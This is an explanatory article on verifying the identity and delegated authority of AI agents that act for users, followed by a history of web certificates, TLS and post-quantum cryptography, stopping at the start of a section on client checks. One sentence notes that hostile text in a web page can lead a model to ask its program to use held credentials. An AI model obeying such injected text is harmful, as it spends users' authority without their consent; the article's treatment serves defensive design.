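# Verifying the identity and authority of AI agents that act for users

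## What must be proved when an agent acts for a user?

An AI agent is a program that asks a language model for the next step, carries it out by calling tools or services, and feeds the result back to the model, repeating until a task is done. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that writes the internet's technical standards), treats such an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running program. Like other workloads, an agent needs a name and a way to prove that the name is its own. Many agents also act for someone else, so the services they call have to check both the agent and whoever it acts for, instead of a single party.

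These agents are now consumer products. Meta's Muse sends email, books travel and shops. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set it up in its first six weeks, and their average purchase was over $200, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its own assistants, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

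Suppose a user, Ana, asks an AI assistant to book her a flight to Lisbon for at most $400. The assistant reads her calendar to find free days and hands the fare search to a second agent run by another company. Then it buys a $385 ticket from the airline. At each step, each side needs to verify something about the other.

| Step | What the calling side must establish | What the receiving side must establish |
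|---|---|---|
| Ana gives the instruction | That she has reached her own assistant and not a lookalike | That the instruction comes from Ana |
| The assistant reads the calendar | That this is the real calendar service, before it presents any credential | Which program is calling, and that Ana let it read entries but not change them |
| The assistant hands over the fare search | That this is the agent it chose | Which assistant is asking, and whether it passes on any right to use Ana's accounts |
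| The assistant buys the ticket | That the site and the price are the airline's | Which agent is calling, for whom, and whether Ana allowed a purchase of this size |

Identifying an agent also matters after it has acted. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) says that perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents is that somebody has to work out who bears the cost when, for example, a trip exceeds the user's budget. This requires records, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend that every deployment log at least the agent, the user it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision and the time.

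### Who is asking, and may they?

Security engineers call any source of requests a principal, whether it is a person, an organisation, a program or a cryptographic key. Ana, her assistant and the airline are all principals. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) puts a guard in front of every resource. The guard must answer "Who said this?" (authentication) and "Who is trusted to access this?" (authorization). It grants or refuses each request based on the principal, the operation and an access rule.

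A service that knows which software is calling still knows very little about whether to allow the call, as Flanagan points out. A service can also sometimes confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. For example, the fare-search agent needs two cities and some dates, and it can check that the assistant's company is a paying customer without receiving Ana's name.

When an agent acts for a user, both the agent software and the user must be authenticated. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, treats these as separate checks and adds to the user check a record of what the user agreed to delegate. In delegation, the user gives the agent limited authority to act for them, and the service can identify both. In impersonation, the agent uses the user's own credentials, so the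 service can identify only the user.

Impersonation remains common because it works on any site with a login form. Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords stored in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). If Ana's assistant logs in to the airline that way, and nothing else in the traffic marks it as an agent, the airline cannot give it fewer rights than Ana has or block it without also blocking her. If she later disputes the charge, the airline's log will record the purchase as hers.

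### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Anyone can type the assistant's name into a message, so a service needs evidence that an impostor cannot copy. Most of that evidence starts with a key pair, two large numbers that a program generates together. The program publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. Computing the private key from the public key would take too long to be practical.

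To sign a message, the program computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the message changes, and transforms the digest with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the result, and the check fails if somebody changes $385 to $585 on the way. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key produced exactly this message. It does not show who the holder is or whether the message is fresh. A copy of a signed order carries the same valid signature as the original, so protocols add timestamps or one-time random numbers to keep the airline from selling Ana the same seat twice.

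A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a name. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that others trust to check names. The airline must already have the authority's public key, which lets it verify any certificate the authority has issued. Lampson and colleagues noted that because the signature protects the certificate, it can be stored in an untrusted database, and the authority can stay offline, where it is harder for attackers to reach. However, certificates from an offline authority need long lifetimes, so a separate online service is needed to withdraw compromised keys quickly.

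An access token is a credential that specifies what its presenter is permitted to do at a particular service. It usually comes from an authorization server, the service that asks Ana for her approval under OAuth. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without giving it the password. In the common format that Kasselman and colleagues describe, separate fields name the agent, the user, the audience (the service that should accept the token) and the permitted scope. For the calendar, these would be the assistant, Ana, the calendar service and "read".

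Kasselman and colleagues also require an agent to prove that it controls the name it presents. They therefore reject the long-lived API key, a fixed secret string that many programs still send with each request, because it conveys no identity and anyone who copies it can use it. They also say the language model must never have access to the credentials. The surrounding program holds them so that hostile text in a web page cannot make the model reveal them. Such text may still make the model request that the program use the credentials, which hiding them does not prevent.

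### Five things "the agent's identity" can mean

People who argue over whether a service knows "the agent's identity" are often talking about different objects.

| Identity of | Question it answers | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Which product is this, in which configuration? | A client identifier, a digest of its standing instructions |
| The running instance | Which process sent this request? | A short-lived certificate or token for that process |
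| The operator | Which company runs it and can answer for it? | A certificate or registration in the company's name |
| The model | Which trained system proposes the steps? | A digest of the model's weights, a published model description |
| The user | For whom is it acting? | The user field of a token |

*AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes a model, a configured agent and a running workload partly by how long the identity of each lasts. A model's identity lasts until someone retrains the model, a configured agent's lasts for a session or a task, and a workload's is shorter still. One configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, and two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity even if they behave differently. An airline therefore cannot use a digest of the weights to determine which of ten thousand assistants bought a ticket. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026)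 accordingly separates an agent's fixed computational attributes from a unique handle assigned to the agent itself. The idea goes back at least to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which proposed giving each instance an identifier together with attributes such as its past incidents, arguing that user accounts and published system descriptions did not serve this purpose.

From a service's point of view, the model is the least stable of the five. Forlini reports that OpenAI already routes different Dots tasks to different models to save computing power, so a single errand may involve more than one. The operator can also swap or retrain a model while the agent's name and key stay the same, and the airline would see no difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks model developers to signal such changes so that the agent's credentials are checked again.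 Without special hardware evidence, though, the airline must rely on the operator's statement about what is running. Lampson and colleagues had already made this point about ordinary programs, noting that anyone who trusts a machine to run a program must also trust the machine's report that it is running that program.

In a dispute over Ana's ticket, the instance, the operator and the user matter most. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes including all three in an agent's identity record, along with its available tools, the scope of its authority, the period of validity and enough evidence to reconstruct what it did. The record has to outlast the process that bought the ticket, because that process may have run for only a minute and a half and the ticket is valid for weeks.

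### The "speaks for" relation

A service that has a connection, a key, a certificate and a token still has to combine them into a decision. Lampson and colleagues did this with a single relation. Principal A *speaks for* principal B, written A ⇒ B, if A's saying something is reason enough to believe that B says it:

(A ⇒ B) implies that, for any statement s, if A says s then B says s.

The relation can be chained, so if A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C, then A ⇒ C. This matters because a computer receives statements directly only from channels, the paths over which messages arrive. Network connections and signing keys are channels, but Ana is not, so her requests to the airline must arrive over a channel that speaks for her. The airline must then find the chain of links from that channel to her.

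New links come from the paper's handoff rule, which holds that if A′ already speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. Certificates use this rule. The airline trusts the authority's key to speak for names, so when a certificate signed with that key states that key K speaks for the assistant, the airline concludes K ⇒ Assistant.

Ana could use the same rule to declare Assistant ⇒ Ana, but that would let the assistant impersonate her. Every statement it made would count as hers, and the conclusion would not show that the assistant was involved. The paper therefore adds a compound principal, "B for A", meaning B acting on A's behalf. To set it up, A must grant the delegation and B must accept it, because a statement from "B for A" commits them both. B then uses the authority by quoting A. Quoting without the grant proves nothing, since B may be mistaken or lying about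 what A said.

With that, the airline can reason about the ticket:

1. Connection C carries the request "sell Ana a seat for $385", which the caller makes in Ana's name. While setting up C, the caller proved that it holds the private key belonging to K. So C ⇒ K.
2. A certificate links the key to a name. So K ⇒ Assistant.
3. Ana granted a delegation and the assistant accepted it. So the assistant, when it quotes Ana, speaks for "Assistant for Ana".
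4. The airline's access rule lets "Assistant for Ana" buy tickets on Ana's account, and the sale goes through.

In practice Ana has no signing key, so the authorization server where she logged in signs the token in step 3. The airline must therefore also believe that this server is authorized to issue such tokens on her behalf.

The system that Lampson and colleagues built at Digital Equipment Corporation worked this way. A user logged in to a workstation and ran an accounting program, which requested a file from a server on another machine. The server's access rule applied to the combination of the user, the accounting program and an approved group of machines, so the same user would have needed separate permission to get the file through another program. A site that accepts Ana's password from her assistant cannot tell which program is acting for her.

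Enforcing the $400 limit requires a weaker link than plain "speaks for". The paper gives the example of "speaks for reads", which covers only requests to read. Ana's calendar grant has that form. Her purchase grant would be "speaks for purchases of up to $400", and the limit works only if it is in the grant that the airline or the payment service checks. If it appears only in the sentence Ana typed, a request for $450 would still have a valid chain. This kind of rule also applies to each request separately, so two $385 tickets would both pass unless someone keeps a running total.

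The chain has to grow to "Searcher for (Assistant for Ana)" only if the second agent needs Ana's authority. It needs none to look up public fares, so the safest arrangement is to pass none on. It would need her authority to look for member fares through her frequent-flyer account.

Authority is harder to prove when a job runs for a long time. A chain of delegations is valid only until its first link expires, and Lampson and colleagues suggested delegations of about 30 minutes, which the user's side would keep renewing. For jobs that continue after the user logs out, they sketched a standing agent that would renew credentials in the user's absence, but wrote, "We have not worked out the details of this scheme." OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* now advertises assistants for such jobs, with "ongoing responsibilities" such as watching several websites for an apartment that fits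 the user's budget. If Ana had asked her assistant to buy a ticket when the fare dropped below $400, it might have needed valid authority for weeks, including while she was asleep, travelling or no longer interested.

In the paper's logic, "Ana says s" means that others may proceed as though Ana had uttered s, whether or not she ever saw it. Ana never saw the $385 fare, but the chain entitles the airline to treat the purchase as hers, and would do so even if the flight landed at three in the morning.

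All of this starts from statements on the channel C. The theory takes those statements as given and leaves it to encryption, wiring or the operating system to justify them. Lampson and colleagues list a network address as one possible channel but note that it is not very secure. If the airline is wrong about who is at the other end of the connection, steps 2 to 4 still go through without an error, and the airline puts a stranger's booking on Ana's account.

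## How did the web come to have channels that can be verified?

Ana's assistant needs to verify the connection as much as the airline does, because it should not send a card number before it knows it has reached the airline. Web browsers have had to check servers this way since the mid-1990s. Agents use what browser makers and certificate authorities built for this purpose: certificates, lists of trusted authorities, and TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections and proves the server's name. Little of it worked well at first, and engineers added many parts only after attacks that exploited their absence.

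### Certificates and SSL

Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, let two strangers exchange secrets as long as each had the other's real public key. Diffie and Hellman suggested looking keys up in a public file, like a telephone directory. The textbook chapter *Who Can You Trust?* describes how an impostor could still intercept messages. She gives Bob her own public key and says it is Alice's. When Bob encrypts a message with it, the impostor reads the message, encrypts it again with Alice's real key and passes it on, so neither Alice nor Bob notices.

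Kohnfelder (1978) proposed the remedy in *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem*, a bachelor's thesis at MIT. The keeper of the file would sign each pair of name and key, producing what Kohnfelder called a certificate. Alice could then give Bob her certificate directly, so he no longer had to consult the file for every new correspondent.

In 1988 the telephone standards body of the International Telecommunication Union published X.509, which gave certificates a common format: a serial number, the names of the issuer and the subject, a period of validity, the subject's public key and the issuer's signature. Software from one maker could then read certificates from another. X.509 also let one authority certify another, so that a checker could follow a chain of signatures up to an authority it already trusted, and it let authorities publish lists of certificates they had withdrawn. Its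 designers intended it for a worldwide electronic directory with entries by country, organisation and person. Nobody built the directory on that scale, but the format remained in use, and early websites had to put their domain names in the field meant for a person's common name.

Netscape, the leading browser company of the mid-1990s, wanted people to enter card numbers on the websites of shops they had never dealt with. So it designed SSL, the protocol now called TLS, and shipped its browser with a built-in list of certificate authorities. The server presented a certificate and showed that it held the matching private key, and the two sides agreed on fresh keys to encrypt the rest of their communication. Netscape never released the first version. In the second, from 1995, an attacker on the network could alter the opening messages listing the ciphers each side supported, and make both sides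 use the weakest one they shared. The third version prevented this in 1996 by adding a check over the whole opening exchange.

SSL changed little about how customers proved who they were. A server could also ask a visitor for a certificate, but few people had one, so sites asked for a password over the encrypted connection instead. While the site used a key to prove its name, anyone who knew a customer's password could log in as that customer. Ana's assistant relies on this when it logs in to the airline with her password.

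### Firesheep and downgraded links

For the next fifteen years, many sites used SSL only for logins and payments and sent everything else unencrypted. After a login, a site gives the browser a cookie, a long random string that the browser attaches to each later request so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again. The site treats whoever presents the string as the user. When those later requests were unencrypted, anybody nearby on an open wireless network could copy the cookie.

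Butler and Gallagher released Firesheep in October 2010 at a conference in San Diego. It was an extension for the Firefox browser that listened to the local network, listed the people logged in to well-known sites, and opened any of their accounts at a double click. Esguerra and a co-author wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that any eavesdropper on the network could take over a session by copying the cookie. Butler and Gallagher (2010) wrote in *Firesheep*, the slides of a talk about the tool, that companies had known of the problem and ignored it for years. eSecurity Planet's *10 Ways to Protect Yourself from Firesheep Attacks* named Amazon, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Twitter among the vulnerable sites. Dropbox was on a separate list of sites that tried to encrypt but omitted the cookie's "Secure" flag, which tells a browser to send the cookie only over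 encrypted connections.

Websites fixed the problem by encrypting the whole site. Many companies had assumed that this would take too much computing power. Google made encryption the default for all of Gmail in January 2010. That summer, its engineer Adam Langley reported that SSL accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on Google's front-end machines. Facebook offered full encryption as an option in 2011 and made it the default in 2013.

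Even a fully encrypted site was vulnerable before the encrypted connection began. People type "airline.com" without "https://", and browsers of the time sent that first request unencrypted and waited for the site to redirect them. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike demonstrated sslstrip, a program that intercepted this request on the network. It opened an encrypted connection to the site, fetched the page, changed every https link in it to http, and passed the page to the victim unencrypted. The connection looked normal from the site's end. The victim's browser displayed the right page and gave no certificate warning, because it had received no certificate to check, so the only clue was a missing padlock.

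HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a standard since 2012, lets a site prevent this with one line in its response:

`Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains`

For 31,536,000 seconds (one year) after receiving this line over a valid encrypted connection, a browser changes every http address at that site to https before it sends anything. It also stops the user from clicking past a certificate error. The first visit is still exposed, so browser makers ship a list of sites that have asked for the rule to apply from the first visit.

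The memory of past instructions and the list of sites are both built into the browser, so an agent that operates a real browser has them. An agent that fetches pages through an ordinary programming library usually has neither, so it will follow an http link planted in a web page without upgrading the connection, unless its developer has set it to refuse http addresses.

### DigiNotar

Encryption of whole sites and HSTS both assume that the certificate is genuine. A browser accepts a certificate for almost any name from any authority on its list, so one badly run authority endangers every site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued certificates for other people's domains. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* summarises the interim findings of the security firm Fox-IT, which identified 531 false certificates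 for 344 domain names and found traces of the attack from as early as June 17, more than a month before it was detected. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* points out that the intruder deleted log files, so the intruder may have issued more certificates than the 531 that investigators could list.

Somebody used a false certificate for Google to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. Accounts of the breach usually give 300,000 victims, but they differ on what the figure counts. IEEE Spectrum reports 300,000 Gmail accounts. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, traces the number to DigiNotar's revocation server, which browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid. The server's logs showed about 300,000 requests from Iranian network addresses. Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor* says that these were unique addresses and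 that more than 99% of the queries during the attack came from Iran. A household or internet café can share one address, and one person can use several within a month, so the number of people affected could be higher or lower than 300,000.

An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, ENISA notes, but the alarm came from a check in Chrome. Google had written the keys it expected for its own sites into the browser, and at the end of August a user in Iran saw the resulting warning and asked about it on a Google forum. Most of the other domain owners had no such safeguard. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla then permanently blocked all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones on Dutch government sites, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

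### Public logs of certificates

A false certificate could stay secret because only the authority and the person who asked for it needed to know that it existed. Three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper, proposed to make every certificate public. Their design, Certificate Transparency, appeared as an experimental internet standard in 2013. It works like this:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends the contents to several independent logs.
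2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises into the certificate and signs it.
4. A browser rejects the certificate unless it carries enough promises from logs that the browser maker recognises.
5. Each log adds the entry and publishes a new signed digest of its entire contents.
6. Domain owners, or monitoring services that they hire, read the new entries and look for certificates that the owners never requested.

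The digest in step 5 is the root of a Merkle tree, a structure that combines digests in pairs. Suppose a log holds four certificates, c1 to c4, and H is the digest function. The log computes

h1 = H(c1), h2 = H(c2), h3 = H(c3), h4 = H(c4)

left = H(h1, h2), right = H(h3, h4)

root = H(left, right)

and signs the root. To prove that it contains c3, the log supplies h4 and "left". The checker computes h3 from the certificate, combines it with h4 to get "right", combines that with "left", and compares the result with the signed root. This is a proof of inclusion. Every doubling of the log adds one digest to it, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 digests of 32 bytes each, which is less than a kilobyte.

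A similar proof shows that yesterday's tree is the beginning of today's. If the log's operator had removed or altered an old entry, they could not produce digests that connect the two roots. Outsiders can therefore check that the log is append-only without trusting its operator.

Browsers normally check the signed promises but mostly skip the proofs of inclusion, partly because querying a log about a certificate would reveal which site the user is visiting. Chrome audits a small sample. A dishonest log could also show different trees to different people, who would discover this only if they compared roots. Logging alone doesn't prevent attacks, because a thief can log a false certificate and use it until the domain's owner notices and the browsers react.

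Even so, detection has changed how authorities behave. In September 2015, Google learned from the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first admitted to issuing 23 improper test certificates. Further searches found 164 more for 76 existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether. Since April 30, 2018, Chrome has required all new certificates from public authorities to be logged.

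### Free certificates and browser warnings

In 2014 a certificate typically cost between ten and several hundred dollars a year. The work was often the larger burden, since somebody had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, install the files and repeat all this before the certificate expired. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015 and is now the largest on the web, made certificates free and automated most of the work. A program on the web server requests the certificate, answers an automatic check that it controls the domain, then installs the certificate and renews it. Certificates last 90 days, which Let's Encrypt chose partly to push site owners into automating. By February 2020 it had issued a billion certificates and served 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff.

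Browser makers pressed websites to adopt encryption during the same years. From January 2017 Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number, and from July 2018 it labelled all unencrypted pages this way. Google's search engine had ranked encrypted sites slightly higher since 2014, and browsers eventually stopped letting unencrypted pages use features such as location.

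The share of Firefox page loads that were encrypted rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020, according to Firefox statistics reported by Let's Encrypt. Google put Chrome's figure at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, depending on the platform, with little change since. These statistics cannot separate the effect of free certificates from that of the warnings, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of sites, had also started giving its customers free encryption in 2014. But the order of events suggests that free certificates mattered. SSL had existed for twenty years before most page loads used it, and Chrome put its label on every unencrypted page only when site owners had a free and automatic way to remove the label.

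Since then, encryption has become the default in browsers. Chrome has tried HTTPS first for typed addresses since 2021. In October 2025, Google announced that a year later Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to a public site without encryption. Those warnings are now in place.

### Shorter lifetimes

Someone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until its certificate expires or browsers learn that the certificate authority has revoked it. The servers that report revocations often fail to respond, so most browsers connect anyway when they get no reply. This lets an attacker who controls the network defeat revocation by blocking the request. Automated issuance made it practical to let certificates expire so soon that revocation matters less.

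The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, had already reduced the maximum lifetime from five years to 825 days, and browser makers then cut it to 398. In April 2025 it adopted Apple's proposal to go much further:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | How long an authority may reuse a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 398 days (from 2021) |
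| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

A site that renewed its certificate once a year will have to renew it at least eight times a year. Domain checks can also be reused only briefly, which limits the harm when a domain changes hands because the former owner can no longer use an old check to obtain new certificates.

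### Larger keys and new mathematics

Short lifetimes don't help if an attacker can work out the authority's private key from its public key. For RSA, the oldest signature method still in wide use, that means finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. The record for the public challenge numbers stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number and puts the security of a key that size at 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2^74 keys one by one. Sixteen days later, on September 19, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors and that the job took ten days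 and about 30 GPU-years.

The best published method for numbers of this size is the general number field sieve. Its work grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to be factored. By this formula a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or some 900 GPU-years if the software is equally good. An organisation with 10,000 GPUs might need a month or two. A 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one, which comes to around a trillion GPU-years.

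So 1024-bit keys are no longer safe, but 2048-bit keys are safe from this method. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November AI agents at Google DeepMind made 1024-bit keys even easier to attack, both by factoring and by forging signatures. Public web authorities gave up such keys more than ten years ago and require at least 2048 bits, but old devices still use them, and so do many mail servers when they sign messages, which is a concern for agents that read email. Researchers set factoring records largely to guide decisions about key sizes. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team behind the 829-bit record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are necessary to update recommended key sizes.

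Elliptic-curve keys, which do the same job with far fewer bits, became the more urgent worry on December 2, 2026. That day, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a press release saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public, and they are keeping the methods secret.

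Neither the agency nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred them from the agency's list of methods to look for. The list covers elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, including P-256, one of the most common key types on the web, but omits RSA. Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the programming language Go, concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" and that RSA and P-384 might serve as stopgaps. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, went further in a post quoted by Tsai, telling readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

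Google's response fits the narrower reading. From March 15, 2027, Chrome will reject any public certificate whose chain contains an authority's P-256 key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found from the public transparency logs that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on such a key; Google estimates 25%. Nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline, so most site owners will get a replacement at an ordinary renewal. Mozilla is also moving away from the standard, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

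Chrome's rule covers only authorities' keys. It does not cover sites' own keys, private authorities inside companies, or the keys that sign access tokens and agents' requests, many of which use 256-bit curves. Valsorda also points out that authentication is not secure until every vulnerable trust anchor is removed. A client that still trusts even one breakable root would accept a forged certificate for the airline, however strong the airline's real key is, much as browsers accepted DigiNotar's certificates for Google.

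### Post-quantum certificates

Replacing RSA and elliptic curves involves two jobs. One is changing how two computers agree on encryption keys at the start of a connection. This is urgent because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Browsers and servers have made good progress by combining an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, so that an attacker has to break both. Post-quantum cryptography now protects 52% of Firefox connections, according to TecStudio's *Firefox acelera criptografia mais forte após alerta da NSA* (2026).

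The signatures that certificates depend on also need to be replaced, but this has gone more slowly because post-quantum signatures are large. An elliptic-curve signature takes up about 64 bytes. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum replacement, needs 2,420 bytes for a signature and 1,312 for a public key. Opening a typical connection involves five signatures (two in the certificate chain, two from logs and one from the server) and two public keys. Together these take up fewer than 500 bytes today and would take up about 14,700 with ML-DSA.

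Merkle Tree Certificates reduce this by making the log part of the certificate. An authority collects a large batch of certificates in a tree and signs the root once. Browsers fetch the signed roots in the background, and the site sends only its public key, a proof of inclusion and one signature made with its own key. For a batch of eight million certificates, the proof has 23 digests, or 736 bytes, so the site sends about 4,500 bytes in total. An authority also can no longer issue such a certificate without logging it, because the proof refers to the log entry. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* that Google expects the first authorities to offer these certificates early in 2027 and that Cloudflare plans to adopt them during that year.

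In November Anthropic showed several cryptographers a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, the mathematical objects on which the new methods ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest. For a fixed number of components, its running time is n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component, which grows far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found no practical danger at present. The standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, and even against their smallest versions the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The group expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the transition, combining methods with different foundations, and building systems that can switch methods quickly. NIST (2026), the US agency that issued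 the standards, also remains confident in them.

### What agent identity would need in order to spread as fast

Sites adopted encryption, and certificate authorities accepted public logs, largely because a few browser makers could reject those that didn't. Chrome's P-256 rule is the latest example, and it most affects Google's own authority, which by Hurst's count accounts for 15 of the 23 percentage points. Agents have no obvious counterpart to the browser. Many thousands of services would each have to require proof of identity, and each would risk losing customers whose agents cannot provide it.

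Browsers also update themselves, but other software often does not. In October 2026 a security researcher reported that the private keys of eight intermediate authorities belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company, had leaked. *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys within hours, but that Linux systems, programming-language runtimes, containers and connected devices could take years to do so. Agents commonly run in such containers and runtimes, so an assistant could go on accepting an airline certificate that Ana's own browser would refuse.

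Public logs work because a company recognises its own domain name in them. Operators could use a log of agent keys in the same way, to notice when somebody registers a key under their name. The log would help users less, because Ana, for example, probably wouldn't want to publish her private permission to spend $400 on a flight so that others could check it.

Let's Encrypt could make certificates free because it checks only whether an applicant controls a domain name, which a program can test without human review. Certificate authorities also sold a more expensive kind, called extended validation, for which staff verified the company behind the site, and browsers displayed the company's name next to the address. Chrome and Firefox removed that display in 2019 after research found that it did not noticeably change users' behavior. An agent's credentials have to cover its operator, its user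 and the limits of its authority, and much of that is closer to what staff verified by hand than to what Let's Encrypt tests automatically.

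## What does a TLS connection prove, and what does it leave unproved?

Before Ana's assistant sends a card number to airline.com, it opens a TLS connection. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the current standard, a minor revision of the 2018 text. The design assumes an attacker who has complete control of the network and can read, change, delete and invent messages. The connection begins with a handshake, in which the server proves its name and the two computers agree on keys. The program around the language model handles the assistant's side of the connection and usually reports to the model only whether the request succeeded.

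### The handshake

The assistant opens with a random number, the methods it supports, usually the name of the site it wants, and a key share. In the simplest form of key exchange, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The assistant picks a secret number a and sends A = g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The airline's server picks its own secret b and sends back B = g^b mod p, along with its own random number. Each side can now compute the same value:

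B^a = g^(ab) = A^b (mod p)

An eavesdropper sees the exchanged values A = g^a and B = g^b but cannot feasibly compute the shared secret g^(ab) from them. Real connections use elliptic curves for this exchange, often combined with ML-KEM. Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared secret and encrypt everything after the server's first reply.

The key shares must be new for every connection. If both sides delete their secrets after use, someone who later steals the server's certificate key can't use it to decrypt past connections. Older versions of TLS also let the client encrypt a secret with the server's long-term RSA key, so anyone who recorded the traffic and stole the matching private key years later could read all of it.

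So far the assistant has agreed on a secret with a party it has not identified. That party could be an interceptor who relays messages to and from the real airline, like the impostor between Alice and Bob. The server therefore sends its certificate next. The certificate alone would not stop an interceptor, because anyone who visits the airline's site receives a copy.

The server's signature stops the interceptor. The server computes a digest of the whole exchange so far, including both random numbers and both key shares, and signs it with the certificate's private key. To read the traffic, an interceptor has to replace the airline's key share with its own. The airline's signature then covers a different share from the one the assistant received, so the check fails. A signature copied from an earlier connection also fails, because the random numbers have changed. The server also signs a fixed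 label, "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify", so that nobody can reuse a signature it made for another purpose.

Finally, each side sends a code:

code = HMAC(finished key, digest of the handshake)

An HMAC is a digest that only holders of a secret key can compute, and here the key comes from the shared secret. A correct HMAC confirms that both sides have the same keys and saw the same messages, and it ties the server's name to those keys. In simpler protocols without an HMAC, a dishonest site could replace the airline's certificate and signature with its own, and the assistant would attribute the airline's replies to that site. SSL gained an earlier form of this check in 1996.

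### How a certificate authority tests control of a domain

The signature shows only that the server holds a particular key. The link from that key to airline.com comes from a certificate authority, which for most certificates tests nothing except control of the domain. The usual automated test works like this:

1. A program on the airline's web server creates an account key and asks for a certificate for airline.com.
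2. The authority sends back a random string.
3. The program publishes a file at a set location on airline.com, containing the string and a digest of its account key.
4. The authority looks up the domain's network address and fetches the file.
5. If the contents match, the program submits the public key for the certificate in a request that it signs with the matching private key, and the authority issues the certificate.

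The program can instead put a digest of the same data in the domain's DNS records, which are part of the public directory that maps names to network addresses. It has to use this method to get a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly below a domain (*.airline.com).

The authority fetches the file over an unencrypted connection, because a new site has no certificate yet. Anyone who can divert the authority's traffic can therefore pass the test. In February 2022 attackers rerouted traffic for a domain of the South Korean company Kakao and obtained a valid certificate for it. They used it to serve altered code to customers of the cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap, who lost about $1.9 million. Authorities must now repeat the test from several distant points on the internet and refuse the certificate if the results don't agree. This stops most local diversions, but not someone who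 has taken over the domain's DNS account, because every point then receives the same false answers.

### What the client has to check

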